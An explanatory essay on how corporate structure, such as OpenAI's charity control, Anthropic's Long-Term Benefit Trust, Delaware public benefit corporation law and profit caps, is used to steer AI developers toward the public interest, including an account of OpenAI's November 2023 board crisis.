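# Company structure, charity control and profit sharing as tools for steering advanced AI towards the public interest

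## What does it mean to steer AI through the structure of companies?

A company's legal structure determines who appoints its directors, who can block its decisions, who receives its profits and whose interests its managers must serve. Most technology companies choose a structure to attract investors and staff, but a few developers of advanced AI have chosen theirs partly to protect the public. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust with no financial stake elect most of its board. Both companies are preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. OpenAI's term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

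### Private profit and public risk

A hypothetical company, Tern, has built a new model. It can release the model now and earn $100 million, or test it for six months and earn $60 million, because some customers will sign with a competitor in the meantime. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to people who never dealt with Tern, a risk the tests would eliminate. The expected damage from releasing now is therefore $100 million, as much as the whole profit. But Tern owns only $500 million, and no court can make it pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million. The shareholders prefer to release now because they expect to make $95 million rather than $60 million, even though society as a whole would gain nothing on average from releasing now and $60 million from waiting.

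Economists call this kind of damage an externality, a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic's 2023 account of its own structure, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, starts from the same idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but members of the general public have no contract with it and so cannot charge for the risks they bear. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, some harmful and some very beneficial.

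Competition makes the problem worse. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and drew more than a hundred million users within two months. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the launch set off a race among AI startups and the large technology companies behind them. OpenAI (2019) had already worried publicly about a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, and said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization to avoid one, even if its investors got nothing. Tern's case shows why a developer might consider such a drastic step. If the competitor's untested model is just as dangerous, waiting costs Tern's shareholders $35 million and may do the public very little good, a problem that better governance inside Tern does not fix.

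The usual remedy is law, which could forbid the untested release or make Tern insure against the damage. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives several reasons why law has been slow to do so. Research, data and deployment have moved into private hands, most governments fear driving innovation abroad, and the international bodies responsible for shared problems work badly. Law also has a more general limitation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applies the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to AI. They point out that no government can make companies bear all their external costs, and that repairing harm often costs more than preventing it, just as removing coal smoke from the air costs more than leaving the coal unburned. Tern's accident would cost least to prevent before release, when Tern's managers may be the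 only people who know that a test is missing.

### Companies, charities and trusts

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board chooses the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Shares can come in classes with different rights. Tern's founders and employees hold common shares, while its venture capital investors hold preferred shares, which pay out first if somebody buys the company and usually bring board seats and vetoes over major decisions. As a startup raises more money, control tends to pass from founders to investors. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a stated beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary company, they are widely thought to owe it to the shareholders. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic observed that all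 these mechanisms push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests, whatever the directors privately think about the public interest.

Shareholders with a conscience may not solve this. Hart and Zingales describe a process they call amoral drift, which can occur once a company has many small owners. Suppose a bidder who intends to skip the tests offers a high price for Tern. Each shareholder may dislike the plan, but knows that a few hundred shares will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who see this coming skip the tests themselves, to keep the share price up and the bidder away. The defenses Hart and Zingales consider all take power from scattered shareholders and give it to somebody else.

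That somebody could be a charity. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. Typically, only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. It could also be a trust, in which trustees manage property on behalf of others. A typical trust has named beneficiaries who can take bad trustees to court. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of a person, so its creator must name somebody to enforce it, or a court will appoint someone.

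Suppose Tern's founders set up a purpose trust for safe AI and issue it a special class of shares, which pay almost nothing but elect three of Tern's five directors. The investors still collect the profits, but they can no longer vote out a majority that insists on six months of tests. Anthropic's trust works in roughly this way, according to the lawyers who designed it (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special share class with a very small financial claim and the power, phased in over time, to elect most of the board. A mission guardian is a body like this, which investors do not choose and which has the power to put the company's mission above profit.

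### Three levers

Tern's founders have used control rights, one of the three tools available to someone designing a company. Control rights are the powers to appoint or remove directors, veto decisions and amend the company's charter. They determine who makes the choice about testing.

Cash-flow rights are the claims on a company's profits or sale value, and they affect what the decision-makers want. If Tern's investors could keep no more than $60 million, with any excess going to a charity, an early release would be worth $55 million to them after the expected accident loss, and waiting would be worth $60 million. They would now prefer to wait. (A ceiling of $1 billion would change nothing at all.)

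Legal duties set out what the decision-makers may or must consider. Tern could become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. Its directors could then choose the tests without justifying them as good for shareholders. Becoming a PBC would not give the public a vote or a share of the profits.

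A designer can combine the levers in almost any proportion. Anthropic's trust has votes and almost no money. The OpenAI Foundation has both. In its October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI exchanged its capped profit interests for ordinary shares in a PBC. *OpenAI Completed Restructuring, Freeing It to Go Public* reported that the charity then oversaw the company and owned 26% of it. The table sorts the main devices, including some that nobody has yet tried at scale.

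| Device | Control rights | Cash-flow rights | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | No | No | Yes |
| Charity that controls the company (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, through its shares | Yes, to the charity's purpose |
| Purpose trust that elects directors (Anthropic) | Yes | Almost none | Yes, to the trust's purpose |
| Ethics board or written charter | Only with a binding veto | No | Only if the text is enforceable |
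| Profit cap: a ceiling on investors' returns, with the excess going to a charity | No | Yes | No |
| Windfall clause: an advance promise to give away a rising share of extreme profits | No | Yes | A duty to pay, if the promise is binding |
| Foundation that spends gains from AI shares | Only if its shares vote | Yes | Yes, to the foundation's purpose |
| Public wealth fund: a publicly owned fund that holds company shares for citizens | Only if its shares vote | Yes | Depends on the law that creates it |

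### From donations to investors, 2015 to 2021

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its announcement, OpenAI (2015), promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", without needing to make a financial return. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

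That expectation was badly wrong. Large models needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for, and a charity has no shares to sell to investors or offer to researchers. Fortune (2019) noted that many corporate AI labs also had the advantage of belonging to companies with their own cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for server time. Musk, the biggest initial donor, had cut back his commitment and left the board in early 2018.

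In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars, and created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the charity's board. This arrangement combined all three tools. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Returns were capped, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Microsoft made a large investment that July.

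In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Press reports linked their departure to worries about how OpenAI was balancing safety against profit. The documents for Anthropic's first big funding round, the same year, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of today's trust. Anthropic thus planned for an oversight body with growing powers while it was first raising money from investors, whereas OpenAI had started as a charity and added investors later.

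### Public law or private design

Many people accept that private incentives are a problem but think company structure is the wrong answer. Jade Leung's 2018 talk for Effective Altruism, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, argues the other side, but first sets out the usual case for the state. States are the only legitimate political authorities, they alone can legislate, and they have a mandate to supply public goods that nobody else will provide. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that when a company governs itself, regulator and regulated are the same party, the public has no say in the standards, and a breach damages little beyond the company's reputation. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* also argues that the public cannot trust one self-interested company, or a hand-picked group of them, to get this right.

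Defenders of internal safeguards mostly reply that somebody has to act in the meantime. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that outside laws and norms did not yet limit its developers as they limit those of other powerful technologies. Anthropic made fairly modest claims for the trust. It called the trust an experiment, said it was not ready to recommend it as an example to others, and expected it to matter in extreme cases rather than in everyday commercial decisions.

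So far this looks like a disagreement about timing, and a country could have both voluntary safeguards and binding rules. Fathom's more serious charge is that voluntary safeguards can weaken political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability. If so, relying on them "in the meantime" could delay binding rules for a long time. They have not prevented such rules everywhere, since the European Union adopted its AI Act after OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their unusual structures. But that is little evidence about the United States, where both companies are based.

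Some proposals would set company structure by law. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, objects that the decision on OpenAI's structure was left to the attorneys general of two states, whose offices lack the resources for such work. Frazier would have Congress create a federal charter for the leading AI developers, with a single authority to approve their structures and hold them to their missions. On this view, structural tools are useful, but companies should not be free to set and change them alone.

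### Weiss's two tests

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, published in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Gad Weiss (2026) considers whether governments should require or encourage such structures. Weiss proposes two tests. First, the structure must change decisions and bring attention to risks that the company would otherwise neglect. Second, it must not destroy the value it is meant to protect. If it scares off the money and talent needed to build useful technology, society may lose more than it gains.

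A mission guardian needs real influence to pass the first test, and votes may not give it that influence. Investors, cloud providers and star founders have informal power, which comes from the money, computing power, talent or knowledge they supply rather than from a legal right. OpenAI's board faced this power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and took him back within five days.

Weiss uses a small model to show that even a perfectly public-spirited guardian can give in to investor pressure. A startup has a product whose net value to society is V. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product less profitable. The only investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. Without funding the company would close, and closure is worth 0 to society.

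- If V is −15, the product is harmful with or without the feature. The guardian refuses to release it either way, and the threat changes nothing.
- If V is −5, the feature would have made the product worth 5. Under the threat the guardian lets the company close, and society loses 5.
- If V is 5, the feature would have raised it to 15. Under the threat the guardian releases the product without the feature, because 5 is better than 0, and society loses 10.

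The guardian in the last case gives in because refusing would leave society even worse off, not because it is corrupt or weak. This result depends on the investor's threat being believable, and a company with several willing funders could refuse the demand. But that supports Weiss's broader point that how much each side depends on the other matters as much as how many votes each holds.

Influence is also useless without good judgment. A guardian with no financial stake has fewer conflicts of interest than a founder, but will usually know less about the technology. How much this matters depends on the product. Losing control of an AI that directs nuclear missiles would obviously be a catastrophe, but estimating how likely that is takes technical knowledge, so the founder is better placed to judge the risk. With a music recommender, the engineering is simple and the effects on culture are hard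 to judge, so an outsider with broad experience may do better.

On the second test, Weiss is concerned about how startups raise money. Most startups fail, so venture investors rely on a few very large successes to cover their losses on the rest, and a profit cap limits what they earn from those successes. Investors may also offer less for shares if they cannot control a sale of the company. Researchers may prefer a job with uncapped equity.

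Anthropic's early history suggests that a famous team can escape much of this. Its first big round raised $124 million when the median for such rounds was $11 million, and the next raised $580 million against a median of $23 million. These two rounds are weaker evidence than they look, because the lead investors, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were known for their concern about catastrophic risk. The 2023 round is stronger evidence, because it raised $450 million and was led by a conventional venture fund, Spark Capital, at the time Anthropic adopted the trust. Weiss accepts that celebrity startups can raise money on such terms but doubts that the typical startup can.

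Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile but not faulty by design, and that regulators should not treat them as a benchmark. The argument is mostly theoretical, since two companies are too small a sample to show much, and it depends partly on how one values speed. Weiss counts slower innovation as a loss to society. In Tern's case, the delay costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, so a structure that forced the delay would easily pass the second test. If the chance of an accident were 0.1%, it would fail. Weiss also asks more of these structures than someone concerned only with OpenAI and Anthropic needs to, because a rule for every AI startup has to suit companies that struggle to raise money at all. The first test is the harder one for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already found willing investors.

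## What does a public benefit corporation have to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have very different owners and boards, but both are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC has little trouble meeting Weiss's second test, that a structure should not scare off money and talent, because it looks much like the ordinary Delaware company that investors already know. The first test, that the structure should change decisions, is harder to meet, and how well a PBC meets it depends on a few short sections of state law.

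### The stated benefit and the balancing duty

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368), a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect may be artistic, medical, religious, technological or almost anything else. Anthropic's stated benefit, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." Directors could cite those words to justify testing a model for another six months, or releasing it early because it may help to cure diseases.

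The board's main duty, under Section 365(a), is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected and the stated benefit. The section does not rank or weight the three. In Tern's case, waiting costs the shareholders $35 million and spares the public $95 million of expected harm (the other $5 million would fall on Tern itself). A board that counts a dollar of harm to the public the same as a dollar lost by shareholders will wait. A board that counts it at a third will release the model now, since a third of $95 million is less than $35 million. Both boards have balanced the three, and the section rules out neither decision. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for safety decisions, as part of a structure that Delaware's attorney general says "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025).

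Section 365(b) also gives directors a good deal of protection through what lawyers call a safe harbor. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Tern's second board would probably be protected, provided it had studied the accident estimate before deciding.

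Section 365(c) also protects directors in two ways. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over balancing, unless it would also create one at an ordinary company. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so. Delaware companies can excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A court could therefore find that Tern's directors had ignored the public and still be unable to make them pay damages.

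A public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement on its public benefit work at least once every two years. The statement must cover the objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards used to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has met the objectives. The board chooses the standards and assesses the company's progress itself, and it doesn't have to use an outside certifier. The public gets to see the statement only if the company's charter or bylaws require it or the company decides to release it.

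### Who can enforce the duty

A shareholder who thinks the directors of an ordinary company have harmed it can sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. According to H2O, a library of free law casebooks, the general Delaware rule on these suits sets no minimum holding, so one share can be enough. But under Section 367, shareholders who sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty must together own at least 2% of its shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The table shows these minimums in dollars, assuming that all the shares are worth the same.

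| Value of the company | Holding needed if unlisted | Holding needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

At an unlisted company worth a trillion dollars, only founders and the very largest investors could sue alone to enforce the balancing duty. Smaller holders could pool their shares, but 20,000 of them would need $1 million each. Listing cuts the required stake by a factor of 10,000, to $2 million, or 0.0002% of the company. A pension fund or a charity could easily hold that much, as could 200 people with $10,000 each. For a PBC of that size, listing therefore does more than anything in the stated purpose to help shareholders enforce the duty. The plaintiffs must still meet the other conditions for a derivative suit, including having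 owned shares when the directors made the decision.

Tern's shareholders could sue to force the six months of testing, but they would be paying lawyers to make their own shares worth less. A few might still do it, especially if they had bought shares for that purpose. Shareholders who meet the same threshold can also sue with the opposite complaint, that the board gave their money too little weight, and they have a much stronger financial reason to do so.

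Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365(b), the stated benefit creates no duty to people who have an interest in it or who are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured in Tern's accident could still sue Tern for damages under ordinary accident law, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance, or go to court beforehand to demand the tests. The bar has a practical basis, since a model with hundreds of millions of users affects people with opposed interests. If each of them could enforce the duty, the directors would face lawsuits whatever they decided.

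But nobody outside the company can represent those people in court, as a state attorney general can for a charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed OpenAI's original plan to leave its charity's control partly because, the signatories said, it would end the attorneys general's power to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiaries. Weiss quotes a later letter from the same campaign that called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". The text of the statute supports the critics on enforcement by outsiders.

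### What ordinary directors can already do

Weiss doubts that directors who want to be careful need the legal protection of a PBC. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend money on safety if they believe it will benefit shareholders in the long run. That is rarely hard to argue, since an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. If a shareholder sues anyway, under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess informed directors without conflicts of interest unless the directors acted in bad faith or the decision was so irrational that it wasted the company's assets.

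Startups have further protection because their investors can promise in advance not to sue over a specific transaction, although the promise must be narrow and reasonable and cannot excuse deliberate disloyalty. Even without such a promise, venture investors hardly ever sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. A founder who worries about greedy directors rather than greedy shareholders can give someone a veto over safety decisions, in the charter or by contract, without becoming a PBC. Weiss accepts that other shareholders might challenge such a veto as a breach of the directors' duties, and that no court had yet ruled on this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars have called the PBC form nearly redundant for much the same reasons.

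For everyday decisions this seems mostly right, but directors need a business reason to use that discretion. Tern's directors could justify delaying the release by saying that an accident would ruin the company's name. If they thought the delay would simply cost shareholders $35 million and protect strangers, they would be safer not saying so. Weiss notes that some scholars consider the duty to put shareholders first practically unenforceable except against directors who openly admit putting others first. A PBC's directors can write the true reason in the minutes, which is a real advantage for a board that has to discuss catastrophic risks frankly.

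The PBC form may also correct the mistaken belief that the law requires boards to pursue profit, since directors of a PBC cannot plausibly claim that the law left them no choice. Hart and Zingales argue that boards drift towards profit partly because of this belief, even when there is no hostile bidder. Lawfare similarly observes that managers have considerable leeway to consider social risks, but that legal and other norms still push them towards profit.

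### When somebody wants to buy the company

Directors of an ordinary company have the least discretion when control of the company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $900 million in cash for Tern and will run the tests, while another offers $1 billion and will skip them. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, the directors must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, which here means the second bid. They can no longer argue that caution will pay off in the long run, because shareholders who are cashed out won't share in any later gains. Weiss concedes this exception in a footnote, but it is probably the best argument for the PBC form, because a sale could undo everything a safety-minded board has protected.

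Whether *Revlon* applied to PBCs was uncertain until July 29, 2026, when the court that hears Delaware's corporate disputes ruled on the sale of a student lender. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe it as the first decision on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors. (Simmerman is also one of the lawyers behind Anthropic's trust.)

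Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes how the lender MPower Financing ran short of cash in early 2025 and was about to fall below the minimum balance it had promised its creditors. Two funds that had lent MPower nearly $109 million, and owned about a quarter of its shares, raised their offer of new money to $20 million one day before the deadline. In return, they wanted the right to convert their loans into shares at a price below that of the last funding round, which would give them nearly 85% of the company. Three independent directors hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders, whose combined stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued, claiming that the three directors had not searched the market thoroughly enough.

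In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), Judge Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price in a sale of control, because such a duty would contradict their duty to balance. Because Tern was a PBC, its board could take the $900 million. Cook did not decide whether courts should review such sales more strictly than everyday decisions, by asking whether the board's balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. He did not need to decide, because the safe harbor covered the three directors. He dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so the shareholders could not file it again.

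The reasoning makes the safe harbor look very wide. The plaintiffs accepted that the directors had no conflict, so they had to show that the directors were uninformed. They attacked only the search for a better price, and Cook ruled that this was not enough when the statute makes directors weigh three interests. Read literally, that ruling would also hinder a shareholder who complained only that the board had ignored safety. The court took a decision that no sensible person would approve to mean waste, where a company gets essentially nothing in return, but MPower had received money that it badly needed.

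The case is weaker evidence that the PBC form changes results. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) notes that the court suggested the claims would also have failed at an ordinary company, under a separate and newer safe harbor. Nobody in the case asked for more attention to MPower's public benefit, so it was not a suit to enforce a PBC's mission. Weiss, writing before the ruling, knew of no reported Delaware suit of that kind. The decision allows a PBC's board to refuse the highest bid for the public's sake but does not require it to.

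If Tern's shareholders are angry about the $900 million deal, they can still replace the directors, even though the directors are protected from lawsuits. They can also sell their own shares directly to the other bidder. The PBC form doesn't remove either power, so a company that wants to survive a shareholder revolt has to change who elects the board.

### Giving up the status

Shareholders can also remove the public benefit itself. When the Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in 2013, it gave appraisal rights to shareholders who opposed an ordinary company's conversion to a PBC, so they could demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes and appraisal rights, but the current version of that section deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. Becoming a PBC, or ceasing to be one,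 is now easier because it takes only an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk launched in 2023, shows how quietly this can happen. It was incorporated in Nevada, which has its own version of the form, the benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI registered as a standard company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, brought the news to the public that December, and described a structure that let xAI put its effect on society ahead of its obligations to shareholders.

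In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit corporation status without announcing it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, it still described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation in November 2024 and again in May 2025. The change became public only in August 2025. Nevada requires benefit corporations to produce annual benefit reports, but a missing report is easy to overlook when few outsiders are looking for it.

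xAI then changed hands. It bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed the combined business on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes the new parent as a Texas corporation. Even if xAI had kept its public purpose, a clause in a subsidiary's charter would not have obliged SpaceX's directors to balance anything.

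## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board fail when it dismissed the chief executive?

The directors of OpenAI's charity controlled its for-profit company. They had long chosen one another, and investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later, Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to leave.

### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever joined the outsiders, giving them the four votes they needed to dismiss Altman.

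Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from press reports. At noon on Friday the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest, though accounts differ on whether the board had already removed him as a director. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' notice.

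Microsoft publicly stood by OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by Thrive Capital. OpenAI's senior managers also argued with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later attributed a similar remark to Toner under oath, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that OpenAI was not in them.

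On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team, and assured every OpenAI employee of a job. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

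The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, a right it gave up the next year because of antitrust concerns. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Trust or safety?

The directors almost certainly had the legal right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Elon Musk in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, also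 concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but found that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

The directors' reasons are harder to establish. WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Much of the early press coverage had described a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it, and safety was apparently still part of the motive, according to Fried and Reiter.

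The former directors' trial testimony mostly fits the review. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, not any single act. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had told an interviewer the same story about Twitter two years earlier (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

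Altman rejected all these accusations. When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading them, he said he disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Few of the people giving these accounts are neutral. Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies, the former directors have reason to defend their decision, and WilmerHale's client was a board that existed because Altman had returned.

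Trust and safety are also hard to separate here. The outside directors relied on OpenAI's managers to tell them which risks needed attention. McCauley testified that the structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. If directors cannot believe what the chief executive says about a safety review, they can do little about safety. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a press account of the trial, lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. The directors could have dismissed Altman over his candor while also worrying about what he was not telling them.

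The board had done little to check one of the more serious allegations against Altman. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. The episode appeared in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for the three outside directors. But Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had heard the story from Murati, had not asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman was supposed to have misreported, and did not know whether the model had been reviewed. Murati had also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. Sutskever said he now thought such second-hand knowledge needed further investigation, and he described the process as "rushed" and the board as inexperienced in such matters.

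Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The same fear probably explains why the directors prepared nobody else for their decision. Sutskever testified that the board then considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, that the other directors were much keener than he was, and that the suggestion may have come from Toner. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner's public reply that this was false and that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic.

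### Money, computing power and staff

The board could replace Altman, but it could not replace the money and computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion, and outsiders believed that much of this came as computing credits instead of cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes a June 2023 interview in which Altman said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. Microsoft's share price fell when the news of his dismissal broke, which gave the company its own reason to want the crisis over.

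The employees supplied the expertise, and OpenAI paid them partly in shares, which they had had few chances to sell. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing the company at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to Thrive went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million, and employees could sell some of them. The charity's rules barred the outside directors from holding shares, so they had no such money at stake.

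This gave the staff a strong reason to side with Altman, but not everyone signed the letter for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Others may have signed out of loyalty or because nearly everyone around them had, and we cannot tell from the 700 signatures how many people had each motive.

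Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to quit believable. Quitting in protest normally costs employees money, and it is pointless if their colleagues stay. The offer meant the whole staff could move together and work for the same boss, with a reliable supply of computing power.

It also left the board in a worse position than the guardian in Weiss's model, who gives in to an investor because the alternative is closure, which is worth nothing to society. If OpenAI had collapsed, its work would probably have continued at Microsoft, where no charity had any control. The remark about destroying the company is therefore hard to defend as a judgment about that week, since closing a company makes nobody safer if its staff and research move to a competitor. It is more reasonable as a general principle, because a charity founded to make AI safe should be willing to close a company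 that has become dangerous.

California Insider reports that Altman also said, in a podcast interview raised at the trial, that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure. Questioned by OpenAI's own lawyer, he added that the outgoing board had, technically, fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The legal structure therefore worked as designed throughout the crisis, and the directors used their legal powers even when they gave in.

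### Superstakeholders and inexperienced guardians

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift to these events, because OpenAI had neither the scattered shareholders nor the unscrupulous bidder of the original theory. The paper introduces "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Superstakeholders who dislike a decision can stop the work, whereas ordinary shareholders can only complain or sell. Like most startups, OpenAI could not afford to pay for scarce talent and computing power entirely in cash, so it paid partly in equity. OpenAI had protected its mission from shareholders, but the equity gave employees and suppliers a similar interest in profit, and they had far more leverage.

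The chapter suggests that the board's insulation may even have made things worse, because directors with no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily business may have had no sense of how the staff and Microsoft would react. It presents this as speculation. It also argues that turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation probably would not have helped. This seems right, because that status protects directors from lawsuits, which were not what defeated this board.

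This explains those five days convincingly, but it is less clear that they show *drift*, which is supposed to be gradual and can happen without a crisis. A board can also badly mishandle a dismissal at a company whose mission is intact. Campbell's testimony is closer to evidence of drift. She said the company became less focused on research and more focused on products, and that both of its long-term safety teams closed in 2024, after new directors had arrived who, in her view, lacked the same safety experience. But Campbell is one former employee, and the closures may have had other causes.

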